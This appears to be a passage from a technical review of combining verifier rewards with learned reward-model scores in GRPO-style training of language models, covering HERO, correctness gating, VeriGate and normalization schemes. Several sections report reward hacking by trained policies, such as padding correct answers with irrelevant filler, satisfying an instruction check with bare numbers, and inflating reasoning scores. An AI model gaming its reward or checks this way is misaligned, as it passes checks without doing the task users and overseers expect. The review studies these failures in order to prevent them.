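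They tested each model on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers, averaging over eight runs, and on two with hard-to-check answers: HardVerify-Math and a set of about 750 textbook questions. On the hard-to-check benchmarks, the model answered each question once, and GPT-4o compared its answer with the reference. Each cell gives the average on the easy-to-check benchmarks, then the average on the hard-to-check ones. Before reinforcement learning, these averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

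| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in all six comparisons. It also had the best averages with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, where training on easy problems gave 40.1 and 32.6, compared with 37.6 and 30.3 for the verifier alone. Of the two benchmarks in the second average, HERO scored lower than the verifier on HardVerify-Math (28.4 against 31.6) but much higher on the textbook questions (36.7 against 28.9).

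HERO's largest gain over the better of the two single scorers came on HardVerify-Math after training Qwen on easy problems, where HERO scored 73.2 and the verifier alone scored 61.0. Chance could easily produce a difference of a few points on these 250 problems, but 12 points is probably too large for that. Smaller differences are less reliable. On MATH500, one of the four easy benchmarks, HERO's training curve starts at 72.8% and the verifier's at 69.2%, before either reward had any effect, even though both runs began from the same model. The reward-model-only figures also probably contain a copying error, because the runs trained on hard and mixed problems have identical scores on all four easy benchmarks.

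Some of HERO's improvement over the rule-based verifier may come from fixing that verifier's mistakes rather than from grading quality. Tao and colleagues also trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, prompting it to judge whether an answer matched the reference. After training on easy problems, the resulting model scored 58.1 on the easy benchmarks and 62.5 on the hard ones. On the hard benchmarks, this more flexible pass/fail judge gained 5.4 points over the rule-based verifier, more than half of HERO's 9.2-point gain. On the easy benchmarks it brought no improvement, while HERO gained 3.7 points.

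Tao and colleagues generated a solution to each candidate problem and put the problem in the hard-to-verify training set if the solution failed the check. The set would therefore include both problems with awkward answer formats and problems that were simply too difficult for the model that wrote the solutions, even if their answers were easy to verify.

### Graded wrong answers, range width and model size

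Several ablations changed one part of HERO at a time, mostly while training Qwen3-4B-Base on easy-to-verify problems. The first removed the reward model's grading from correct answers, from wrong answers, or from both.

| Grading | Easy benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Correct answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

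Grading wrong answers helped more than grading correct ones. Tao and colleagues explain that wrong answers contain many kinds of mistakes, so ranking them gives the policy more to learn from. The choice of reward model probably matters too. AceMath-7B-RM, like the Qwen reward model, learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, so the highest-scoring answer that the verifier rejects may be nearly right or even correct. A reward model that favored confident, polished writing would rank wrong answers by something that has little to do with solving the problem.

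The next ablation varied the width of the ranges, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal.

| Width | Easy training: easy benchmarks | Easy training: HardVerify-Math | Mixed training: easy benchmarks | Mixed training: HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 58.8 | 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

The narrowest range worked best on easy problems and the middle one on mixed problems. Most differences from one range to the next are small compared with the likely noise, but on easy problems both measures fall steadily as the range widens. This fits the idea that the reward-model score should have only a small influence when the verifier is accurate.

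Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference. The average on the easy benchmarks rose from 62.0 to 62.8, and the score on HardVerify-Math fell from 73.2 to 71.4. Tao and colleagues conclude that HERO doesn't need a large reward model. One would also expect this result from narrow ranges, because they leave even a better reward model little room to influence mixed groups.

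### When every response gets the same verdict

The bounds limit the reward model only if the group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all four responses fail, HERO places them in one range, where their rewards are $-\alpha$, $-\alpha/3$, $+\alpha$ and $+\alpha/3$. Their standard deviation is $0.745\alpha$, so dividing by it cancels $\alpha$, just as it cancels a fixed weight on the reward model. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, +1.34 and +0.45 for any range, as if there were no verifier. The Qwen formula doesn't prevent this either. It gives −1.60, −0.06, +0.98 and +0.68 in the all-wrong group, which differ from HERO's advantages only because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Yang and colleagues largely avoided such groups through their choice of problems, while Tao and colleagues deliberately train on them.

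The results on hard-to-verify problems fit this account. Tao and colleagues note that many of those prompts received only failing verdicts, so in most of these groups HERO would have trained on the reward model at full strength. HERO averaged 56.8 on the easy benchmarks, close to the 55.1 from training with the reward model alone and far above the 47.4 from the verifier alone. With a reward model that tracks correctness, this was better than learning nothing from those groups. But relying on the reward model this way is riskier than it looks, because the reward-model-only run on similar data later collapsed, and a narrow range offers no protection when every answer in a group is wrong.

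The range would matter again under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. A width of 0.05 would then give advantages of −0.05, −0.02, +0.05 and +0.02 in the all-wrong group, compared with +0.45, +0.55, −0.45 and −0.55 in the mixed one, where the typical advantage is about 13 times as large. A developer could also give wrong answers no reward-model score, though the ablation suggests that this would have reduced HERO's accuracy.

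The cancellation also conflicts with how Tao and colleagues explain the width ablation. They suggest that data with many uniform groups benefit from wider ranges because these create more variation within those groups. Under GRPO with the division, the width has no effect on a uniform group, apart from the small constants in the denominators. If wider ranges did help on mixed problems, either the benefit came from groups that contained both verdicts or the training code left out the division.

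### HERO's weight on each prompt

HERO has a second component, which gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary widely. For a group whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(\sigma_r - \bar\sigma)\big),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a running mean of the standard deviations and $k$ sets how sharply the weight rises. The main text of the paper gives a weight between 0.5 and 2.0 with $k=5$, while the appendix gives 0.4 to 3.0 with $k=6$. The final reward is $w\hat r_i$. Tao and colleagues intend this to shift effort from easy prompts to difficult ones.

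Multiplying every reward in a group by $w$ also multiplies the group's standard deviation by $w$, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, in both mixed and uniform groups. Training should proceed as if the weight were always 1. Yet in the ablation, adding the weight raised the average on the easy benchmarks from 60.8 to 62.0 and the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2.

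The difference between the two runs has three plausible explanations. The code may multiply the advantages rather than the rewards, as the section's heading, "Variance-aware advantage reweighting", implies. It may multiply the rewards but omit the division by the standard deviation. The weight may also have canceled in that division, in which case the runs differed only by chance. Neither version of the paper shows which explanation is correct. Tao and colleagues' October 2025 preprint has the same heading and equation, and the conference version describes GRPO's advantages without giving the formula.

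The answer affects how far the other ablations can be trusted. If the prompt weight canceled, two equivalent runs can differ by 1.2 points on the easy benchmarks and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. The effect of a larger reward model would be well within that noise, as would several of the differences between range widths. HERO's 12-point lead over the verifier on HardVerify-Math would still exceed it.

If the code multiplied the advantages by the weight instead, it could enlarge the advantages in all-wrong groups, because the weight depends only on how much the reward-model scores vary, not on the verifier's verdicts. A group of failures with widely spread scores could get a weight near 2, which would raise C's advantage from +1.34 to almost +2.7. A mixed group whose responses all had about the same reward-model score could get a weight near 0.5, even though the verifier had clearly separated its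 correct answers from its wrong ones.

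## Paying the preference reward only for correct answers

Bounding the reward-model score keeps correct answers ahead of wrong ones, but it still ranks the wrong answers by their reward-model scores. When every answer in a group fails, that ranking alone determines the update. Gating removes the ranking by giving the preference reward only to responses that pass the verifier, so C, the higher-scoring wrong answer in the running example, gets no more reward than D.

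### Forms of the gate

Liu and colleagues write the gate as a threshold $t$. Reward $r_k$ counts only when another reward, $r_l$, reaches it:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_l \ge t],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

If $r_l$ is a pass/fail verdict $v$, this is the same as the product $v\,r_k$. The two differ when a verifier gives partial credit. A program that passes nine of ten tests would earn nine-tenths of the preference reward under a product and none of it under a threshold of 1.

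A product on its own pays only for preference, so a correct answer with a very low reward-model score earns little more than a wrong one. Adding a base payment for correctness fixes this:

$$R = v\,\big(1 + \lambda\, g(s)\big),$$

where $g$ maps the reward-model score $s$ into the range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the largest possible bonus. *Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, uses this form with $\lambda = 0.5$ and adds a separate reward for correct formatting.

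With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $g(s) = \sigma(s/2)$, the correct answers A and B get rewards of 1.37 and 1.44, and the wrong answers C and D get 0. The table gives the four responses' advantages in this case, and in the cases where all four fail or all four pass.

| Group | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.66, +0.74, −0.70, −0.70 |
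| All wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All correct | −1.60, −0.06, +0.98, +0.68 | −0.08, 0.00, +0.05, +0.03 |

A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so correct answers score higher for any positive $\lambda$ and any group size. A correct answer can still get a negative advantage. If seven of eight responses pass, and six of them earn 1.5 while the seventh earns 1, the seventh has an advantage of −0.5, compared with +0.5 for the other passes and −2.5 for the failure.

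In the all-correct group, the reward model alone determines the update. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences between its scores up to a standard deviation of 1, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Without the division, the typical advantage is about 14 times smaller than in the mixed group.

### Pitfalls

The simplest mistake is to multiply the verdict by a raw reward-model score. The score's zero point is arbitrary, so the score may be negative, and a correct answer with a negative score gets a lower reward than a wrong answer. The next table shows the mixed group with every score lowered by five points.

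| Reward | Scores as given | All five points lower |
|---|---|---|
| $v\,s$ | +0.30, +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 | −1.63, 0.00, +0.82, +0.82 |
| $v\,\sigma(s/2)$ | +0.81, +1.18, −0.99, −0.99 | +0.27, +1.52, −0.90, −0.90 |
| $v\,(1 + 0.5\,\sigma(s/2))$ | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.91, +1.08, −1.00, −1.00 |

With the raw product, the shift makes the update favor both wrong answers. The sigmoid prevents this, and the base reward keeps the advantages nearly constant.

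Per-source normalization causes a different problem. A gated reward is zero for every wrong answer, so it already contains the verdict. In the mixed group, the verdict and $v\,\sigma(s/2)$ have a correlation of 0.99. Standardizing each and adding them with equal weights gives A to D +1.81, +2.18, −1.99 and −1.99, which counts correctness about twice. Raising the weight of the gated reward to make style matter more also raises the reward for being correct.

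Gating also limits how much the policy can learn about preferences from hard prompts. The reward model can rank correct answers only if a group has at least two of them. Under GRPO, a single correct answer among eight responses gets an advantage of +2.65 however high or low its bonus is. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 94% of groups of eight contain fewer than two correct answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

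Verifier errors also do more harm. If the verifier wrongly rejects B, then B loses both the base reward and the bonus, and its advantage falls from +1.05 to −0.58, the same as for C and D. Such rejections are common on problems whose answers are hard to check.

Any reward that doesn't depend on correctness brings back the problem of all-wrong groups. *Thyme* gives its formatting reward whether or not the answer is right. If every answer in a group is wrong and only the formatting varies, GRPO reinforces the well-formatted wrong answers at full strength.

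A gate also can't prevent a policy from exploiting the second score while keeping the answer correct. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on grade-school mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for varied responses. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which raised the diversity score. The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response, but the model switched to filler that superficially resembled the prompt. They did not see this behavior when they replaced the correctness check with a reward model, which scores the whole response. A reward model behind a gate might therefore penalize irrelevant filler, though it could still reward padding that looks thorough.

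### A length reward for correct answers only

Liu and colleagues tested gating in their mathematics experiments with DeepSeek-R1-7B. With gating, a response received the length reward only if its answer was also correct. Each cell below shows accuracy, then the share of responses over the 4,000-token limit.

| Benchmark | GRPO, ungated | GRPO, gated | GDPO, ungated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
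| MATH | 94.1% / 0.5% | 93.2% / 2.7% | 93.9% / 0.1% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| AMC | 83.8% / 0.6% | 82.9% / 8.6% | 84.0% / 0.3% | 85.9% / 3.8% |
| Minerva | 53.2% / 0.2% | 53.2% / 2.5% | 53.8% / 0.1% | 53.4% / 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 60.2% / 1.1% | 59.1% / 10.3% | 59.7% / 0.4% | 60.8% / 6.2% |

Adding the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3%. It also brought accuracy on AIME above the 55.4% the model had scored before training, a level neither ungated run reached. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three other benchmarks, and the average stayed at 68.3%.

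With the gate, overlong responses became more common in every comparison, most of all on AIME. A wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so the policy has less reason to cut its reasoning off early. The training curves fit this explanation. The policy trained with the ungated reward quickly learned to write short responses, and its correctness fell early in training. Correctness dipped only slightly with the gated reward and then recovered.

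GDPO's double counting may explain why it left fewer overlong responses than GRPO. Suppose that eight of 16 responses are correct and only one of those is short. GRPO adds the rewards, giving 2 for the short correct answer, 1 for a long correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so being short counts as much as being correct. GDPO standardizes the gated length reward separately, and because only one response earns it, that response gets a large value. Before the batch step, the short correct answer has an advantage of +4.87, the long correct ones +0.74 and the wrong ones −1.26. The gap between short and long correct answers is then about twice the gap between long correct answers and wrong ones.

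The length reward is a fixed rule, so these results don't show how a gate performs with a learned score that the policy can exploit in many ways.

### Gating a learned score

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method for code generation called Consistency-Gated GRPO, which an earlier version of the paper called Posterior-GRPO. A response earns 1 point for valid formatting and 1 point if its program passes every test. A learned score for the quality of its reasoning adds up to 1 more point, but only if the program passes every test.

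To train the reward model, the researchers had a larger language model write a line of reasoning for each coding problem, then improve it or add subtle flaws to it. The reward model learned from pairs of these versions with the Bradley-Terry loss, so its training data reflect a language model's deliberate edits rather than human preferences. The researchers used the same reward model to train three policies. The baseline is GRPO without the reward model's reasoning score.

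| Policy and test | Before training | GRPO | Gated reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, four coding benchmarks | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three mathematics benchmarks | 24.5 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

The gains are similar in size in all three settings, though more than half of the mathematics gain comes from solving two more AIME problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the gated method also used 23.4% fewer tokens than GRPO.

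Fan and colleagues compared the gate with two alternatives over the first 500 training steps. One added the reasoning score to every response's reward, and the other multiplied that score by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench, with plain addition doing worst. The mean reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps under addition while coding performance stagnated, whereas the score rose slowly and stayed moderate under the gate.

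This is a useful test of whether wrong answers should earn any reward, because even with plain addition, a wrong program could at best tie with a correct one. The reasoning score never exceeded 1. The damage therefore probably came from ranking wrong programs by their reasoning, especially in groups where every program failed. Fan and colleagues similarly describe reasoning scores for incorrect programs as noisy and open to exploitation.

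Fan and colleagues also tried a general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, with the same gate, but it produced a weaker policy than their own reward model did. The two models were almost equally accurate at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning in 219 checked pairs (61.6% for Skywork and 62.6% for their own). Neither was far above the 50% expected by chance, which makes the gains from the gated score more surprising. A test with so few pairs may miss differences between reward models that matter in training.

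While building those pairs, the same researchers observed that some programs with good reasoning fail because of a small slip, such as a missing import, and some with flawed reasoning happen to pass the tests. Under the gate, programs of the first kind get no reward for their good reasoning, while programs of the second kind can still earn the bonus.

### When passing the verifier isn't enough

In instruction following, a verifier often checks only a small part of what the user wants. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but can't judge the explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a check like this by returning little more than the numbers 0 to 4. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trains models on rewards from such checks.

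Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, add a gated bonus to that reward. Their second score is $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the model from before reinforcement learning assigns to the response when it sees the request without the constraints. A response that ignores the request should have a low $\ell$. If $r_v$ is the share of constraints satisfied, the reward is

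$$R = \begin{cases} r_v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0,\\ r_v + 0.1\cdot \mathbb{1}[r_v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

The lower limit $\ell_0$ is the score of the earlier model's own response to the full prompt, and $\ell_1$ is the score of its response to the request alone. A response must satisfy at least one constraint to earn the bonus, and it earns nothing if its likelihood exceeds the upper limit. The upper limit is there because models rewarded directly for likelihood had learned to repeat phrases, which makes text more predictable without improving it.

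The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning trace, and a Tülu 3 model of 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request. The table gives averages over the five settings.

| Training | Constraints satisfied (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
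| Verifier with gated bonus | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the verifier alone made the responses much worse. Training on the combined reward preserved their quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. On three other benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics, models trained on the combined reward beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the verifier alone did so in 14.

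The likelihood score is not a learned preference, and its upper limit makes it harder to exploit than an unbounded reward-model score. The results are for the two gates together, so they don't establish how much the bonus contributes. If all the responses in a group satisfy the same share of constraints, GRPO scales differences in the bonus up to full size, even though the bonus is only 0.1.

### Using the learned score only when every answer fails

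VeriGate reverses the gate by using a learned score only when every response in a group fails. If a group contains both passes and failures, it trains on the verifier alone, and if every response passes, the group contributes nothing. The table compares VeriGate with a gated reward and with HERO's stratified normalization.

| Group | Gated reward | HERO | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | no learned score | learned score ranks all answers | learned score ranks all steps |
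| Mixed | learned score ranks correct answers | learned score ranks answers with the same verdict | no learned score |
| All correct | learned score ranks all answers | learned score ranks all answers | no learned score |

The learned score comes from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution and not the whole response. Let $r_{i,k}$ be the score of step $k$ in response $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. VeriGate credits each step with its own score and those of all later steps, then standardizes the sums over every step in the group:

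$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}.$$

All tokens in step $j$ get the advantage $A_{i,j}$. If each response in the running example were a single step, an all-wrong group would get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +1.34 and +0.45, the same as when a developer adds the two scores with fixed weights. By design, then, the learned score alone determines the advantages in these groups under VeriGate. That makes sense if the reward model scores steps for correctness, but if it scores polish, training would reinforce C, the highest-scoring wrong answer.

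The sums also favor long solutions. Suppose one wrong solution has two steps, another has four, and the process reward model scores every step 0.5. The first step of the longer solution gets an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the shorter one gets −0.16. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every sum $c_{i,j}$ rises by the same amount, and argue that this makes the method harder to exploit. The proof doesn't cover a policy that inflates every step's score equally, because the sums for early steps would then rise more than those for late ones.

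They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on math problems, with eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six benchmarks. The averages below are unweighted. The product reward is the product of a solution's step scores, and it replaces the verifier.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, verifier only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, verifier only | 26.6 | – |
| Product reward | 10.0 | 40.9 |
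| Product reward, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 | – |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The paper describes the gains over GRPO as about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, in which solving one more AIME problem counts as a 50% improvement for the larger model. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the total gain without any learned score.

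The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. Restricting the product reward to all-wrong groups raised the smaller model's average from 10.0 to 26.7. With VeriGate's own step scores, the gate added six points.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with the product reward on problems that GRPO had failed to solve after one pass through the data. The product reward's score rose rapidly while accuracy stayed almost flat. VeriGate's scores were more moderate. Since most groups on these problems contained only failures, the gate can't explain the difference, which probably comes from comparing individual steps. Accuracy barely improved with VeriGate either, so it prevented an obvious exploit, but the model didn't learn to solve many of these problems.

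### Whether wrong answers should earn anything

In HERO's ablation, ranking wrong answers helped more than ranking correct ones, which conflicts with what Fan and colleagues found for code. Wang and colleagues found evidence for HERO's result in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. In one run, both responses in every pair had wrong answers, and a learned score for the reasoning determined which one to prefer. On 16 of 19 benchmarks, this run beat one that used randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. On MATH500, the model scored 39.6 before training, 43.4 after training on the correct-and-wrong pairs, and 48.4 after training on the pairs of wrong answers.

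Most of that reasoning score came from a general reward model, so the benefit is not limited to scorers trained on correctness. But the researchers chose the pairs before training, so the policy couldn't keep searching for wrong answers with higher scores. Fan and colleagues' policy could, and its reasoning score reached its maximum within 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues also trained with GRPO, where such a search is possible, combining the verifier and the reasoning score without a gate. Across three models and eight benchmarks, the combination beat the verifier alone in 22 of 24 comparisons, so giving wrong answers a learned score doesn't always ruin online training. The experiment had no gated run, however, so it's unclear whether withholding that score would have worked better.

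The size of the reward matters too. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) has a model answer each question twice from the same reasoning. The reward is 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.3 if the two agree on a wrong answer. Rewards of 0 and 0.5 for agreeing on a wrong answer both gave worse results than 0.3. Agreement is easier to define than human preference, but the result suggests that a small reward for a wrong answer can be better than none.

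Gating the preference reward on correctness makes the most sense when the reward model measures style, because a well-written wrong answer may be no closer to a correct one. When the score tracks progress toward a solution, the gate discards useful information, including on the hardest prompts, where the verifier provides none. One compromise is to grade failures with a rule and passes with the learned score. Fan and colleagues tried this by adding a rule-based reward that penalizes a program most for not compiling, less for crashing, and least for failing a test. After 400 steps, the combination solved 27.1% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 25.3% for the gated reasoning score alone and 24.1% for the graded rule alone. The percentages fit a test of 166 problems, so the combination's lead over the gated score is only three problems.

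## Batches in which different prompts have different scorers

A developer can also score mathematics and coding prompts with the verifier and open-ended prompts with the reward model, then compute one gradient step from the whole batch. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem then earns no reward for being polished, because the reward model doesn't score it. One scorer can still outweigh the other, however, because every prompt contributes to the same parameter update, and prompts with larger advantages contribute more.

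Suppose that a batch contains four prompts with four responses each. The first mathematics problem has the same verdicts as the running example.

| Prompt | Scorer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | verifier | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics 2 | verifier | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter | reward model | 1, 7, 9, 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Advice | reward model | 3.6, 4.8, 5.2, 6.4 | 5 | 1 |

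The next table gives the typical size (root mean square) of each prompt's advantages under four normalizations. The last column is the verifier prompts' share of the batch's total squared advantage, a rough measure of their influence on the update.

| Normalization | Mathematics 1 | Mathematics 2 | Letter | Advice | Verifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |
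| Dr. GRPO | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 0.20 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 1% |
| Group mean, standard deviation per scorer | 1.41 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 50% |

The letter and the first mathematics problem count equally under GRPO, but the letter's advantages are ten times as large under Dr. GRPO. This is like training on letters with ten times the learning rate.

### One divisor for the whole batch

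Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, propose normalizing over the batch instead of the group. The basic version works even with a single response per prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}.$$

Normalizing all the scores together goes wrong when the scorers have different zero points. The 16 scores in the example have a mean of 3.375 and a standard deviation of 4.18. A correct mathematics answer gets an advantage of −0.57, a wrong one gets −0.81, and even the worst piece of advice gets +0.05.

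The damage is limited because adding the same constant to every advantage for a prompt doesn't change the expected gradient. The constant's effects on different responses cancel on average. With only a few responses per prompt, they don't cancel exactly, so the offset adds noise. Hu and colleagues report that this version works best with symmetric rewards such as −1 and 1. In a mixed batch, a developer who samples one response per prompt could subtract a separate mean for each scorer.

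For several responses per prompt, the same researchers subtract the group mean first:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m_{\text{group}}}{\sigma'_{\text{batch}}}, \qquad \sigma'_{\text{batch}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\sigma_g^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of group $g$. The second equation holds when all groups are the same size. This normalization removes the offset, but the ratio of ten between the letter and the mathematics problem remains because every prompt has the same divisor. The result is Dr. GRPO with a different learning rate. GDPO's batch step also uses one divisor, but Liu and colleagues apply it after normalizing each group, when the scales are already equal.

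When a group's rewards are nearly identical, their standard deviation is close to zero, and GRPO's division by it enlarges meaningless differences to the same scale as meaningful ones. This is a more serious problem than the one Hu and colleagues raise, that the advantages explode, because no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 for eight responses.

The experiments in the REINFORCE++ paper favor the batch divisor. With a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems using Python, REINFORCE++ with the group mean averaged 24.1% on competition benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. In a test of overfitting that used only 30 competition problems for training, GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems and 0.0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. Each experiment used one kind of scorer, so none tests the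 balance between scorers in a mixed batch.

### Scores that start on the same scale

Using one divisor causes fewer problems when all the scores have similar ranges. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) also normalize over the whole batch, but they keep every reward between 0 and 1 to match ordinary pass/fail rewards. A language model compares each response with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the response being correct.

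Restricting all scores to the range 0 to 1 limits their standard deviation to 0.5, which prevents a score with a standard deviation of 5 from outweighing the verifier's. Standard deviations can still differ within that range. If the judge's probabilities for one prompt all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, their standard deviation is at most 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pass/fail group that is evenly split.

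*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical score for creative writing with a comparison. It picks one response from the group at random, and a judge model compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't, with no further normalization. Writing and mathematics can then share a scale, because the reward for a mathematics answer is also 1 or −1. However, the random choice adds noise. If the chosen response is the worst of four, the other three all get +1, even if one of them is only slightly better.

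### A divisor for each task or scorer

Another approach estimates one standard deviation for each kind of prompt. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, needed this because they trained on nine tasks involving long documents, each with its own rule-based score. Their advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\sigma_u^2},$$

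where $U$ is the set of prompts from the same task and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of prompt $u$'s group. Treating each scorer as a task gives the last row of the earlier table. The mathematics prompts and the open-ended prompts now have equal total squared advantages. Within the open-ended prompts, the letter still counts five times as much as the advice, because its responses differ more in quality according to the reward model.

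To measure the imbalance, Lv and colleagues computed the mean absolute advantage for each of nine tasks, then divided the standard deviation of these values by their mean. This ratio was 0.54 for Dr. GRPO, 0.34 for GRPO and 0.18 for their own method. They attribute GRPO's remaining imbalance to differences in scale between tasks. A likelier cause is that tasks differ in how often their groups have uniform or lopsided scores, because GRPO already scales the advantages in every group with unequal scores to the same standard deviation. The mean absolute advantage is zero in a group with uniform scores, and in a group with one pass in eight it is only 66% as large as in an evenly split group.

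For a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised average accuracy on long-document benchmarks from 53.0 to 62.2, while the new method raised it to 63.0. The new method also weights prompts by difficulty, so the divisor may not account for all of the modest 0.8-point gain over GRPO.

*OneThinker* (2025) trains one model on many image and video tasks. It computes a standard deviation for each task from moving averages of the task's reward and squared reward, instead of from the current batch. The researchers report that without dividing by a standard deviation, sparse rewards such as those for mathematics dominated training, while tasks with small-range rewards, such as locating objects in an image, had too little influence. A verifier can therefore dominate training if the other scores vary even less.

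A standard deviation computed from a task's pooled rewards includes differences between prompts as well as within groups:

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \text{mean of } \sigma_u^2 + \text{variance of the group means}.$$

This is a drawback for reward models, whose zero point can differ arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. In the example, the pooled standard deviation of the eight reward-model scores is 3.91, which gives the letter a typical advantage of 1.28. If every score for the advice prompt were 20 points higher, the letter's typical advantage would fall to 0.54, even though no response had changed relative to its group. Lv and colleagues' formula avoids this because it averages only the spreads within groups.

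Distributions with equal standard deviations can still differ in shape, so a rare pass gets a much larger advantage than a pass in an evenly split group. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that prompts with rare passes can dominate an update under GDPO as well, and normalizes by quantiles instead. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) argues that every method based on subtracting and dividing preserves the shape of the score distribution, including its extreme values. It maps reward ranks onto a fixed distribution, which limits the size of the advantages.

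### What sets the balance once the scales are equal

Under GRPO, each group with unequal scores has advantages of the same typical size. The verifier's share of the update then depends roughly on how many such groups it has and how much weight the loss gives them:

$$\text{share}_v = \frac{n_v(1-u_v)\,\ell_v}{n_v(1-u_v)\,\ell_v + n_r(1-u_r)\,\ell_r}.$$

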